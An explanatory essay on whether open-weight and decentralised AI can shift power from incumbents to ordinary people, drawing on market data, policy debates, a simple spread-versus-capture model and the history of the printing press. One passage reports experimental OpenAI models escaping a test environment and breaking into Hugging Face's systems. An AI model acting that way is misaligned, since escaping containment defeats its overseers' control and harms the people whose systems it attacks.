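# Whether decentralised AI can shift power to ordinary people before incumbents capture it

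## What decentralised AI is and who controls AI now

Decentralised AI is artificial intelligence that people can run, change or build without permission from a single controlling company or state. By contrast, a service such as ChatGPT keeps its model on computers that the maker owns or rents, and the maker decides who may use it, for what and at what price. Developers in several countries have released models that anyone can download, and some groups have tried to train models together over the internet. Many supporters expect this work to shift power from large companies and governments to ordinary people if it spreads before those companies and governments gain control of it. People expected much the same of radio, personal computers and the internet, so the history of those technologies can be used to test this expectation.

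### Models, weights and compute

An AI model is a program that turns an input into an output by doing arithmetic with a very large set of stored numbers, called weights. In a language model, the input is text, cut into short pieces called tokens, and the output is a probability for every token that could come next. A chatbot writes its whole answer by picking one token, adding it to the text and doing the arithmetic again.

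The weights start as random numbers, and training changes them. A computer runs the model on a stretch of text, compares its prediction with the token that came next, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have made the right token more likely. Developers repeat this over trillions of tokens, then train the model further on the kinds of task they want it to handle. At the end they have a file of weights. Anyone with the file and a machine with enough memory can run the model, which engineers call inference.

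Training and running AI models both need compute, meaning chips and time on them. Researchers often measure it in equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, and that it used roughly half its compute that year for research and training and the rest for serving users.

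Computing power, or compute, depends on chips, which must be manufactured and cannot be copied like files. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026), a proposal for training models on networks of small machines, lists the features that make compute easy to control: outsiders can detect it, count it and shut people out of it, and its supply chain is concentrated. This makes compute a likely chokepoint, meaning a resource that users cannot easily replace and whose owner can therefore set terms for everyone who depends on it.

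### Four meanings of "decentralised"

Network engineers once used "decentralised" fairly precisely. *Defining Decentralization* (2026) draws on Paul Baran's early work on communications, which distinguished centralised networks, decentralised networks with a hierarchy of intermediate hubs, and distributed networks in which every point connects to its peers. Machine-learning researchers use the word more loosely, often for any system in which the data stays with the participants, whatever the shape of the network. In arguments about AI and power, the word covers at least four properties, and a system can have any one of them without the others.

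The first is that anyone can download the weights. Such a model is called an open-weight model. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released one with 2.8 trillion weights, and in the model card, *Kimi K3*, it promises "frontier intelligence openly available". Frontier models are the most capable in existence at a given time. But one company built K3 and set its licence, and hardly anyone can run it at home. Yotta Labs (2026), a vendor of AI computing, gives the download size as 1.56 terabytes, about a hundred times the memory of a laptop with 16 gigabytes, and reports that Moonshot recommends 64 or more AI chips. Ollama, a program that many people use to run models on their own computers, lists K3, but according to iGeeksBlog's *Kimi K3's open weights are here*, the listing sends the work to Ollama's servers and requires a paid subscription. Smaller open-weight models, such as OpenAI's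 gpt-oss-20B, do run offline on a well-equipped Mac.

The second property is local AI, a model running on hardware that its user controls. Google's Chrome browser provides an example that has little else in common with K3. The computer scientist Alexander Hanff found that Chrome was downloading a 4-gigabyte file of weights for Gemini Nano, a small Google model, without asking the user. Engadget's *Chrome downloads a 4GB AI file without user consent, researcher alleges* reports that its writer then found the file in a normally hidden folder on a Mac. According to TechBriefly (2026), Google replied that users have been able to disable and remove the model since February 2026. The model runs on the user's machine, but Google built it and put it there.

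Third, many parties can train a model together. In federated learning, a coordinator sends the current weights to each participant, say a group of hospitals. Each hospital trains the model on its own patient records and sends back the changes to the weights, but not the records. The coordinator averages these changes and starts another round. But the coordinator chooses who takes part and can keep the finished model to itself. For this reason, Singh, Lu and colleagues object in *A Perspective on Decentralizing AI* that federated learning leaves control of access and distribution with a few organisations. Newer peer-to-peer versions do without the coordinator. A company can also spread one training run over several of its own data centres while keeping full control of it. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) predicts that this technique will help the leading AI companies get round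 limits on electricity supply and so reinforce their dominance.

The fourth property is shared ownership and government. Singh and colleagues suggest data cooperatives, in which members would decide together how others may use their data and could take their own data with them if they left. Suppose that a patients' cooperative hired a cloud company to train a diagnostic model, kept the weights private and let members vote on who could use it. The patients would control the model, even though a single contractor had trained it and nobody could download it or run it at home.

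Permission links these cases to the definition of decentralised AI given at the start. Gemini Nano is local AI but a poor example of decentralised AI. Kimi K3 is a good example for an organisation with a rack of chips, but a much weaker one for a person with a laptop.

### Why open-weight is not open source

Journalists and companies often use "open-weight" and "open-source" interchangeably, but the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, distinguishes between them. An open-weight release can include only the weights. Under version 1.0 of the Initiative's Open Source AI Definition, people must be free to use a system for any purpose without asking permission, study how it works, modify it, and share it with or without changes. To grant these freedoms, a developer has to release the weights, the complete code for training and running the system,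 and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build "a substantially equivalent system".

The rule on data lets a developer hold back data it cannot share, such as medical records, if it describes where the data came from and how it selected, labelled and filtered it. Many well-known models still fail to meet the definition. In published slides, the OSPO Alliance (2025), a network of open-source offices, gives OLMo, Pythia and Amber as examples of open-source AI, and lists Meta's Llama, Mistral's Mixtral and IBM's Granite as systems that do not comply. The Open Source Initiative notes in *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* that half of the ten most-used models in a 2026 survey by Mozilla carry a licence it approves, but warns that they may still not meet the definition.

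A user who has only a model's weights can run the model, test it and train it further on new examples, but cannot find out what went into the original training or repeat it with different choices. The Open Source Initiative worries that the developer's decisions then become everyone's defaults. A few developers' decisions affect many users, since about 200 models, 0.01% of those on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, account for nearly half of all its downloads.

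### Power, capture and ordinary people

Power is the ability to get outcomes that others would resist, or to refuse what they demand. It includes the ability to bargain, organise or leave for an alternative. A small firm that could move its software to a downloaded model next month has some power over its AI supplier's prices, even if it never moves.

An incumbent is a company or state that already holds power in the field a new technology enters. Capture happens when an incumbent gains control of a technology that others could previously use without its permission. "Regulatory capture" is narrower and refers to an industry gaining control of its regulator. An incumbent can capture a technology without involving a regulator, for instance by buying its rivals or owning a part that everyone needs. In AI, it would have to capture something other than the weights already in circulation, because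 nobody can recall those, as Hrant Kostanyan points out in the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026).

Open models often benefit different people from the ones their supporters say they help. *The ATOM Report* (2026) describes open-weight models as becoming basic infrastructure for researchers, start-ups and governments, a list that does not include individuals. "Ordinary people" here means people with no particular technical skill or capital, in their lives as workers, patients, tenants, customers and citizens. Developers, small firms and states are separate groups, and a gain for one of them may not reach anyone else.

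Kostanyan recounts an incident that shows the difference. In July 2026, experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. When Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models, the safeguards blocked the forensic work as hacking, so the staff turned to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model. The open model gave Hugging Face power in the sense just defined, because the company could do something that its usual suppliers' models would not do, though Hugging Face is a technology company with engineers who knew how to use the model.

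Kostanyan urges countries to develop their own open-weight models so they depend less on foreign suppliers. A government that succeeds gains bargaining power against foreign companies, but it could use the same models to watch its citizens more closely.

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 specialists to rate 24 kinds of AI risk. The specialists rated them anonymously over three rounds and could revise their ratings after reading one another's reasons. They placed the centralisation of power among the five most severe risks, and judged AI users and the general public the most vulnerable to AI risks overall. These are opinions about the next five years, and the researchers caution against reading the panel's probabilities as real-world frequencies.

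### Who controls AI at the end of 2026

Most companies that build on AI pay a provider per token to use its models through an API, an interface that lets their software send text to the provider's servers. Kostanyan writes that three providers account for roughly 88% of this use among US enterprises. Kostanyan works for Reflection, a maker of open models, and so has an interest in the point, but the figure comes from Tully, Redfern and colleagues (2025), in *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise*, a report by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures. They surveyed 495 decision-makers at US companies in November 2025, asked what share of their AI work ran on each model, weighted the answers by the size of the customer, and treated the result as an estimate of spending.

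The 88% figure was out of date by the end of 2026. Menlo Ventures' *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* (2026), based on a new survey from September, puts the three providers at 95%.

| Share of US enterprise use of AI models | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, spending | 40% | 55% |
| OpenAI, spending | 27% | 31% |
| Google, spending | 21% | 9% |
| The three together, spending | 88% | 95% |
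| Open models, spending | 6% | 4% |
| Open models, tokens | 11% | 19% |

Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, which is a reason for some caution, and neither survey covers consumers or companies outside the United States.

The last two rows move in opposite directions because open models are cheaper per token. *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍！* (Yue [岳], 2026), a Chinese newspaper account of the survey, gives the average price of a million tokens as $0.13 for open models and about $0.70 for closed ones. If open models process 19% of tokens at these prices, their share of spending is (19 × 0.13) ÷ (19 × 0.13 + 81 × 0.70), or about 4%. Revenue shares therefore understate how much open models are used. The amount of use is less certain, since Mozilla puts it at roughly a third of real-world use, while the Open Source Initiative, citing Mozilla's report, gives 20% of tokens.

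Spending on open models is itself concentrated. Yue reports that Chinese models account for 89% of what US enterprises spend on open models, with Moonshot's Kimi alone accounting for 61%. Meta's Llama is down to 7%, though Tully and colleagues had found it to be the most widely adopted open model in US enterprises only a year earlier. The leading open model can evidently change quickly, but in this case the lead passed from one large company to another, much younger one.

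Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024, although its data do not capture every chip. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud companies, including some of these five. A business that switches from Anthropic to a downloaded copy of Kimi K3 may well run it on Amazon's chips.

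The owners are still building. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) lists the 2026 capital spending forecasts of four of them as of late October: $220 billion at Amazon, $195–205 billion at Google, $170 billion at Microsoft and $135–145 billion at Meta. These forecasts total $720–740 billion, including some spending unrelated to AI, such as on Amazon's warehouses. That is about four times the $177 billion a year that Menlo estimates all enterprises now spend on using AI.

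## The argument and its speed condition

Many supporters of decentralised AI think that investment on this scale leaves them little time. In a commentary for *Fortune*, the entrepreneurs David and Daniil Liberman (2026) warn that if people wait until a few owners control the infrastructure, the next generation will be "choosing between permissions" rather than between models. The Libermans are trying to build a rival supply of compute, so they have a stake in the warning. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, also wrote in August 2026 that centralisation worries him more than the specific risks other people talk about.

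Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. AI capability is a source of power.
2. Decentralised AI gives people a capability that nobody can withdraw.
3. People can turn that capability into power.
4. The gain lasts only if decentralised AI takes root before incumbents control the chokepoints.

The last premise is the speed condition. Its "only if" makes speed necessary but not sufficient. A technology could reach every household in five years and still leave ordinary people no stronger if they could not turn it into power. Supporters who urge everyone to hurry sometimes write as though speed were enough.

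### The quick and the strong

The speed condition is older than today's AI industry. The security expert Bruce Schneier gave a full early version of it in *The Battle for Power on the Internet* (2013). In the 1990s, he wrote, many people expected the internet to defeat censorship and let small companies compete with giants. Some of this happened, but by 2013 he thought governments and large companies were "winning big".

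Schneier argues that technology magnifies the power of whoever uses it, but that people and institutions adopt it at different rates. Dissidents, hackers and criminals have no bureaucracy to slow them down, so they gain first. Large institutions adopt it later but have more power to magnify. He calls this a contest of the quick against the strong. For example, Syrian dissidents organised on Facebook, which the government used to work out which of them to arrest.

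Schneier calls the delay between quick adopters of a technology and the slower institutions that follow them a "security gap". When people began doing business on the internet, criminals followed immediately, and he estimated that the police took a decade to catch up. He expected such gaps to widen as technology changed faster, giving quick adopters more time with each new tool.

Most people are not among the quick, however. Schneier writes that they are "stuck in the middle", without the skill to evade governments and companies or to protect themselves from criminals, so they accept the default settings and whatever terms come with them. They give their data to a few large companies in return for convenience and protection, an arrangement he compares to feudalism. In *The Quick vs the Strong* (2017), he still thought the trend favoured the strong, but added that such trends tend to be cyclical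 and that newer technologies could shift the balance back within 20 years.

### Avert, diffuse, democratise

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine based a programme for AI on a similar worry in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). The title refers to the "resource curse", the tendency of governments that live on oil revenue to neglect citizens whose taxes and labour they hardly need. Drago and Laine fear that states and companies will have just as little reason to invest in people once AI does most of the work. Laws that share out the proceeds would help, but the authors doubt that these would last by themselves.

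They propose three kinds of work. The first is to avert AI catastrophes by technical means, so that nobody has a good reason to tightly restrict the technology. Their examples include screening orders for synthetic DNA, testing wastewater for new pathogens and using AI to rewrite insecure old software. They want governments to fund this work on the model of Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that sped up the development and rollout of Covid vaccines.

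Drago and Laine argue that developers should also diffuse AI widely. In the near term, they favour tools that make workers more productive and leave them in charge, and models that a small firm can easily train on its own knowledge. They hope local hardware will eventually become as common as phones. Later, when human labour is worth less, people would need to own parts of the AI economy. One possibility is that a person has an agent aligned to them alone and keeps what it earns.

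Finally, they would democratise institutions through campaign finance reform, faster courts and legislatures, and AI tools that track lobbying or show politicians in detail what voters want. These measures are meant to keep governments responsive even when people have lost their economic leverage.

The programme depends on a period in which people working with AI outperform AI working alone. During that time many people could acquire skills, savings and a foothold in the new economy. In 2025 Drago and Laine expected the period to last at least a few years and argued that the right tools could lengthen it. They conceded that it would end, and that the most talented people might gain far more than everyone else while it lasted.

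### Wu's cycle

Tim Wu, a law professor at Columbia University, drew his version of the speed problem from history. In *The Master Switch* (2010), he traced the American telephone, radio, film and television industries and found a recurring pattern he called the Cycle. Amateurs and small firms start in an open field. A company or cartel then takes over and closes it, and the industry stays closed until a new invention or the government reopens it.

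Two parts of Wu's account matter for AI. First, customers had reason to welcome the closed system, which often worked better initially because one large company could offer a more reliable and polished service than many small ones. Second, incumbents learned to watch for the invention that might replace them, and to buy or suppress it early. Wu named this the Kronos effect, after the Greek titan who ate his children.

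If the Cycle is a general rule, a technology that spreads fast gains only a temporary period of openness. But Wu set out to write about information empires, so he was less likely to include technologies that never produced one. He also left open whether the internet would break the pattern. He wanted to keep content makers, network owners and device makers separate, so that no company could use control of one industry to close the others. This remedy did not rely on speed.

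### How well the premises hold up

Governments already behave as though AI capability is a source of power. In June 2026 the US government required a licence before any foreign national could use Anthropic's most advanced models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Britain then began to assess what losing access to such models would cost its economy, as Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*

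But AI also makes incumbents more capable. If a tenant and a landlord both get an AI lawyer, the tenant gains on the landlord only if a cheap AI lawyer is nearly as good as an expensive one. Drago and Laine discuss this in a footnote and find no general answer. In financial trading or a race to a discovery, a slightly better system may win everything. Where the result depends on having the right piece of information, extra intelligence may add little. For example, a tenant whose lease plainly forbids the rent increase only needs a model good enough to find the clause.

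The American restriction is also the best evidence that people should care whether someone can withdraw their AI. Anthropic responded to it by switching off Fable 5 for every user in the world, according to *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays*. The restriction was temporary, but the security researcher Niels Provos concluded that no political order can revoke a model whose weights people already hold, as Noqta (2026) reports. Even Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepts this in a July 2026 company post, though he considers it a danger.

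A file of weights is only part of a capability, though. An organisation that downloads Kimi K3 still needs dozens of chips or a cloud company willing to rent them, and the cloud company can refuse. No one has to release the next version, either. People are certain to keep only a fixed level of capability, which becomes less useful against incumbents as the incumbents' models improve.

The weakest premise is that people can turn capability into power. Schneier thought most people could not use the internet's power because they lacked technical skill. Chatbots lower this barrier, since anyone who can describe a problem in plain language can use one. Price may be another barrier. Drago and Laine imagine a system that can do most of a skilled job for about $20,000 a year. A company could replace an employee with it, but few individuals could afford it. They expect open models to push such prices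 down.

The best evidence for this premise concerns organising. Schneier argues that the internet was only a change in degree for large institutions, which could already coordinate thousands of people, while scattered groups could now do so for the first time. He cites the campaign against SOPA and PIPA, two American copyright bills, and the Gezi protests in Turkey. Such campaigns need many people who want the same thing, and a model on a laptop does not provide them.

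Writers disagree about whether decentralised AI must succeed quickly to shift power to ordinary people. Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, argues in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* that the internet stayed open because particular people made particular choices at critical moments, while telephone and computing companies had every incentive to close it. This suggests that the chance to keep AI open can be lost. The economist Christian Catalini argues in *Intelligence wants to be free* that open networks do win eventually, but in a different form from the closed product they set out to replace, as when the free operating system Linux failed on the desktop and succeeded years later in the cloud. If Catalini is right, a movement can fail at first and still matter. But he fears a long period before open networks win in which companies and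 officials decide who may use the best AI.

### Amodei's objection and the replies

In August 2026 Amodei raised a more basic objection, which implies that the main chokepoint already has owners. The investor Gavin Baker had said on a podcast that, according to people he trusted, Amodei thought Anthropic might one day be the only private company. Anthropic denied it. In response to Amodei's support for regulation, Baker then argued that concentrating powerful AI in a few companies and governments could be more dangerous than spreading it widely, as Benzinga's *Anthropic Left as the Only Private Company in the World?* recounts.

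Amodei replied on X that this was a false choice. He argued that AI tends to concentrate power whatever the law says, because models improve as developers put more compute and data into them (a pattern known as scaling laws), so those who can spend the most get the best models. He said open weights "help some" but shift the concentration to whoever has the most chips. He thinks those are roughly the same leading AI companies, perhaps joined by the hardware makers.

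He would rather limit power through institutions. He offers a crude analogy with courts, which can seem stuffy and elitist but protect vulnerable people better than mob justice. Good institutions, he writes, "vest power in ideas rather than people". He also denies that regulation must favour the largest companies. California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI that Anthropic supported, exempts developers below $500 million, and Anthropic wants stricter tests for frontier models than for less advanced ones.

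Baker argued that if AI is dangerous, people must decide whether concentrating it or spreading it is the greater danger, and that history gives little reason to trust people with absolute power to be kind. According to TechFeed, a Japanese site summarising a report in *The Decoder*, he considered the debate settled because almost every major company except Anthropic had signed a letter by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, in support of open models.

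The signatures do little to answer Amodei, because we would expect a chip maker like Nvidia to support open models if open weights moved power towards hardware. The computer scientist Yoav Artzi points out in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that Nvidia benefits when many developers train and run models and none of them is large enough to design its own chips.

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, argued instead that AI strengthens human intelligence by widening access to knowledge, as printing and the internet did, and that a society needs AI systems with varied values for the same reason it needs varied media, according to TechFeed. TechCentral.ie (2026) reports that in June he had compared the American restriction on Anthropic's models to banning the printing press. Amodei's objection is weaker against LeCun's argument about variety than against Baker's argument,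 because many models with different values can run on one company's chips. But LeCun's argument is about what people can read and ask, and doesn't settle who controls the machines.

A stronger reply to Amodei is that the owner of a chip has less control than the owner of a closed model. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5, its users could not take the model elsewhere. An organisation with K3's weights can move them to another cloud company or another country. Open weights therefore prevent a single supplier from cutting off access, provided that the owners of compute compete with one another and are not all subject to the same government. Five companies hold 71% of the world's AI compute, which weakens this protection, but users are still better off with five possible suppliers than with one.

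Amodei's own remedy has a similar weakness, because incumbents can take control of institutions too. The investor David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, responded to him by citing the economist George Stigler's work on regulatory capture. Sacks predicted long queues at "a DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that issue driving licences. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) had already warned that proposed safety rules would leave frontier AI open only to people working at a few companies.

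Kahn thinks Sacks exaggerates, since San Francisco regulates its restaurants closely and still has more than 3,000 of them. Kahn grants that the big chains probably find compliance easier. The comparison makes regulation look a little better than it should, because opening a restaurant does not cost billions of dollars. Still, it shows that a licence need not produce a monopoly, and that whom a rule helps depends on its details.

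### Who coordinates, and what happens after a disaster

Even if compute were plentiful, people would still have to organise its use. Cosmos Institute's *When Decentralization Fails* makes this point against activists who want communities to own AI infrastructure and build small models for their own needs. Somebody has to pay for the machines, set technical standards, settle disputes over data and keep large companies from absorbing the project. The Institute argues that voluntary agreement cannot do all this because communities lack the money, expertise and legal authority. It also asks who would speak for a community, since the people who turn up to meetings are often activists and professionals, and an organised minority can take over.

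The objection is strong against shared training and community-owned data centres, but much weaker against one person running a small model at home, because that person doesn't need anyone else's agreement.

The Institute's alternative draws on Elinor Ostrom, a political economist who studied how communities manage fisheries, forests and irrigation. Many of their arrangements failed, but those that lasted tended to put users in charge, let them monitor one another as they worked, and have several overlapping ways of enforcing the rules. In eastern Spain, for example, farmers' associations divide the water within each canal, and disputes between them go to a tribunal that meets every Thursday outside Valencia Cathedral.

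For AI, the Institute proposes that existing bodies act as checks. A medical licensing board could refuse to certify practices that use unsafe tools, and an insurer could charge them more. These checks could constrain AI companies without waiting for decentralised models to catch up, but the Institute admits that a few companies would still build the frontier models. The checks would also give power to professions with interests of their own. A reader commenting below the essay gives the example of taxi drivers, who might call a technology unsafe when they really object to losing their jobs.

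A disaster could undo any of these arrangements. If someone used a freely available model to cause mass deaths, governments would probably take control of the technology and might not give it back. Drago and Laine expect almost no change in policy after an apparent malfunction or a small crime, but they expect a government attacked by a rival country to speed up its own AI development. They expect centralisation after a terrorist attack that clearly relied on AI, or after an AI system caused or attempted mass killing on its own. They cite the historian Robert Higgs, who argued that governments tend to keep the powers they acquire in a crisis.

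Schneier had described the mechanism in 2013. Society tolerates some crime, but as technology lets each criminal do more damage, society tolerates fewer criminals and accepts harsher measures against them. Those measures also affect the people in the middle.

This complicates the speed condition. Releasing powerful models faster gives more people a foothold, but if defences lag behind, it also raises the chance of a catastrophe, which would bring the strongest response. Drago and Laine's programme therefore puts averting catastrophe first. Konwinski instead responds to the same danger by arguing that more researchers should be able to study the most capable systems, since open criticism is how medicine and aviation found their mistakes.

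### Two meanings of "outpace"

The claim that decentralised AI must outpace capture can mean two things. One is that it needs a head start, because incumbents can no longer take the technology back once enough people depend on it. The Libermans' warning about locked-up infrastructure and Konwinski's point about critical moments fit this reading. The other is that the race never ends, with people continually gaining ground and incumbents continually taking some of it back. Schneier's remark about cycles and Wu's history fit this reading better.

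A simple model makes the difference clear. It is an illustration made for this purpose, taken from none of these writers, and its numbers are invented. Let S be the share of some activity that is free of incumbents' control, such as the share of AI use that needs no company's permission. Its rate of change is

dS/dt = aS(1 − S) − cS

The first term describes spread, at rate a. People who already use the free technology bring in those who do not, so growth depends on the size of both groups and slows when few people are left to join. The second term describes capture, at rate c. Incumbents take back a constant fraction of the free share each year.

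In an endless race, S stops changing when the two terms are equal, which happens at S = 1 − c/a if a is larger than c. If c is at least a, the free share shrinks towards zero. If a is 0.8 a year, for example, the free share settles at 75% when c is 0.2 and at 25% when c is 0.6. In the second case, the technology still spreads faster than incumbents capture it, which meets the slogan's condition, but incumbents end up with three-quarters of the activity.

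The free share tends towards the same level wherever it starts, as long as some free activity exists. With a at 0.8 and c at 0.6, if a movement wins a 90% free share early and then stops fighting, that share would fall below half in under two years and keep falling towards 25%.

The head start needs an extra assumption, because the equation contains no point of no return. Suppose that incumbents do nothing at first, and that they can no longer recapture the technology once its free share passes 50%, perhaps because too many voters and businesses rely on it. With a at 0.8, no capture and a starting share of 1%, the free share grows like this:

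| Years since the start | Free share |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 2 | 5% |
| 4 | 20% |
| 6 | 55% |
| 8 | 86% |

Incumbents who respond in year four, when the technology has a fifth of the activity, can still take it back, but year six is too late because the free share passes 50% after about 5.7 years. Starting at 2% instead of 1% would bring the 50% point forward by less than a year, while doubling the rate of spread would bring it forward by almost three. On this reading, a short delay by incumbents can decide the outcome permanently, whereas in the endless race it only postpones the result.

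The model treats capture as gradual, but the owner of a chokepoint can change the terms for everyone at once. It holds both rates constant, though incumbents learn and a disaster could suddenly raise the rate of capture. It treats spread and capture as opposites, although Google's installation of Gemini Nano on people's computers was arguably both. S measures activity rather than power, so a free share of 25% might consist entirely of software companies. It also doesn't count the bargaining power of customers who could leave but never do.

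### Five means of capture

The rate of capture in the model stands for several quite different actions. Five of them can be tested against the history of earlier technologies and against AI:

- Purchase. An incumbent buys the companies that make or spread the new technology.
- Refusal to connect. An incumbent with a large network keeps newcomers off it, so that their customers can reach only one another.
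- Law and licensing. The state requires permission, or sets conditions that only large organisations can meet.
- Control of something users also need. The technology stays free, but an incumbent owns the chips, wires, shops or data without which it is of little use.
- Hosting the free product as a paid service. An incumbent runs software that anyone may copy, charges for the convenience, and keeps the customers and the revenue.

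Schneier on Security's *On the Need for an AI Public Option* observes that large technology companies profit from AI start-ups by selling them cloud services, and then often buy the start-ups too.

Of the five, only law can make it a crime to keep using the free version. After a purchase, people may still have their old copies. A small network that cannot connect to the large one still works for its own members, and anyone can download a program that a cloud company also rents out. Download and user counts can therefore keep rising while incumbents take control, so the cases have to show who could set terms for whom.

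## The printing press in Europe, 1450 to 1700

Several governments controlled printing for long periods, but no ruler governed more than a part of Europe, and a book banned in one part could be printed in another. Yann LeCun drew on a more familiar picture, of printing as a technology that rulers could not stop, when he compared the American restriction on Anthropic's models to banning the printing press.

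### How copying became cheap

Johannes Gutenberg set up Europe's first press with movable metal type in Mainz around 1450. To print a page, a workman arranged small metal letters in a frame, inked them and pressed paper against them. Arranging the letters was slow, but the same frame could then print hundreds of copies. In 1483, for example, the Ripoli press spent 3 florins on typesetting for every 20 pages of an edition of Plato and printed almost 1,000 copies. A good scribe charged 1 florin to write out 20 pages once (Dittmar and Seabold, 2019, *New media and competition*). Typesetting therefore cost the same as three handwritten copies, leaving aside paper, ink and work at the press.

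Book prices kept falling as the number of printers grew. The same two economists report in LSE Business Review that the price of a book fell by 2.4% a year for more than a century, which compounds to about 91% over 100 years. This was partly because books became plainer. After adjusting for changes in content and format, they find a fall of 1.7% a year, or about 82% over 100 years. Estimates of output vary more. Rubin (2012), in *Printing and Protestants*, puts the number of books printed by 1500 at nearly eight million, while Fourie, in *What is an Incunabulum?*, gives about 20 million volumes, followed by almost 200 million over the next century.

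Gutenberg tried to keep his method secret. When one of his partners died, he sent a servant to dismantle a press before the heirs could get it. The hard part was casting letters from a precise mixture of lead, tin and antimony, and the first known published instructions for this date from 1540. Secrecy failed anyway because his apprentices and associates left to start their own firms. *Information Technology and Economic Change* (Dittmar, 2011) counts 205 European cities that had a press by 1500.

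These printers needed nobody's permission. Printing was a new trade, so the guilds had no rules for it. The Church was one of its best early customers, ordering indulgences, papal decrees and propaganda for a crusade against the Turks. But a full set of equipment cost as much as a craftsman earned in four to ten years, so most printers needed a wealthy backer.

Books were also heavy, and damp ruined them. Sending 21 books from Lyon to Medina del Campo in Spain cost as much in transport and insurance as a skilled craftsman earned in 30 days. Carrying one copy to another town and reprinting it there was often cheaper. A ruler who wanted to suppress a text therefore had to watch every press a single copy could reach, including presses in other rulers' lands.

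### Measuring what the presses did

Towns that got presses already differed from other towns when the first printer arrived. Most obviously, they were bigger, so a simple comparison might only measure the effect of size.

Dittmar compared the growth of cities that had similar populations, locations, universities and political institutions. Those that acquired a press before 1500 had grown no faster than the others from 1400 to 1500, but grew about 60% faster from 1500 to 1600. Printers might still have picked cities with good prospects, so he also used distance from Mainz as an instrumental variable, which is a measure that affects whether a city has a press but should affect its growth only through the press. The first printers came from Gutenberg's circle in Mainz and travel was expensive, so nearby cities tended to get presses earlier for a reason that had little to do with their prospects.

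Dittmar estimates that an early press added 78 percentage points to a city's growth between 1500 and 1600, using only the differences in adoption that distance from Mainz predicts. Distance from Amsterdam, London, Paris, Venice or Wittenberg gave no such result, which supports the idea that Mainz mattered because of printing. The estimate is very uncertain, with a standard error that implies a 95% range from about 1 point to more than 200. His simpler comparisons, which give about 20 points, are a safer guide.

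The advantage was concentrated in ports. Dittmar attributes this to printers selling hundreds of manuals on commercial arithmetic and bookkeeping, which were most useful to merchants with access to cheap sea transport. This is good evidence that printing enriched trading towns, but a town can grow without its people gaining power.

Rubin's question bears more directly on power, because he studied whether towns broke with the Catholic Church, the strongest incumbent of the time. Without adjustment, towns with presses were if anything less likely to turn Protestant, probably because presses had gone to bishops' seats and university towns where the Church was strong. Rubin adjusted for these features and for distance from Wittenberg and Zürich, where the reformers Martin Luther and Huldrych Zwingli were based. He then used distance from Mainz in the same way as Dittmar.

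| Year | Effect of a press on the chance of being Protestant, after adjustment | Same effect, using distance from Mainz |
|---|---|---|
| 1530 | no clear effect | 52.1 points |
| 1560 | 9.4 points | 43.6 points |
| 1600 | 11.0 points | 28.7 points |

The published article, Rubin (2014), estimates the effect by 1600 as at least 29 points. But the estimates in the two columns differ widely, and the larger ones assume that distance from Mainz influenced religion only through printing. When Rubin tried another statistical method, the effect for 1600 disappeared. The evidence that presses helped the Reformation in its first decades is fairly convincing, but it doesn't settle how much they helped.

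A more important limit here is that Rubin's results come mostly from the Holy Roman Empire, a patchwork of princes and self-governing cities covering Germany and its neighbours, because he could learn nothing from countries where every town made the same choice. Dittmar counts early presses in 56 cities in what is now Italy and 24 in Spain, compared with 40 in Germany. Italy and Spain stayed Catholic and the Church kept its power there, even though presses had spread at least as fast as in much of Germany.

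### Many printers in one town

Dittmar and Seabold found that book prices in a town fell by 25% when one more printing firm entered. They also found that Protestant ideas spread more in towns where several printers were competing just before October 1517, when Luther circulated his 95 theses against Church abuses.

Dittmar and Seabold needed a change in competition that was unrelated to a town's character, because a lively town might have attracted both printers and reformers. They used the deaths of printers, since firms often agreed not to compete and these agreements tended to collapse when a partner died. For example, Venice's two largest printers formed a syndicate in 1480, but both were dead within a year and it dissolved. Dittmar and Seabold compared 191 German-speaking cities by how many active printers had died between 1508 and 1517, before anyone could have known that Luther was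 coming. The deaths brought in new firms, and the affected towns later produced more Protestant works. They found no sign that the age of firms explained the result, as it might have if new printers were younger and bolder than the ones they replaced.

Competition among printers mattered partly because town councils were customers. A council usually gave its official work to one printer, who risked losing it by offending the council. Other printers had less to lose. In Strasbourg all five major firms printed Protestant works, including the one run by Johann Grüninger, a committed Catholic. Dittmar and Seabold's *Media, Markets and Institutional Change* found that competition made the most difference in cities with the least autonomy from feudal lords.

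### Luther's protectors

In 1521 the emperor Charles V declared Luther an outlaw and banned his books, but Luther's prince, Frederick of Saxony, hid him in a castle. The legal historian Sarah Ludin describes how dozens of city councils and princes then made Lutheran reforms to their churches, although this broke local, church or imperial law and Catholic clergy took them to court. Of the 65 cities that answered directly to the emperor, 50 accepted the Reformation permanently or for a time.

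Saxony was divided between two rulers. Frederick's cousin George, who governed Leipzig, enforced the ban and controlled the presses in his territory, without much affecting what his subjects read. In 1524 Leipzig's printers complained to him that they faced ruin because they could not sell the Catholic tracts they had in stock, while customers wanted the Lutheran ones that came from Wittenberg, in Frederick's half.

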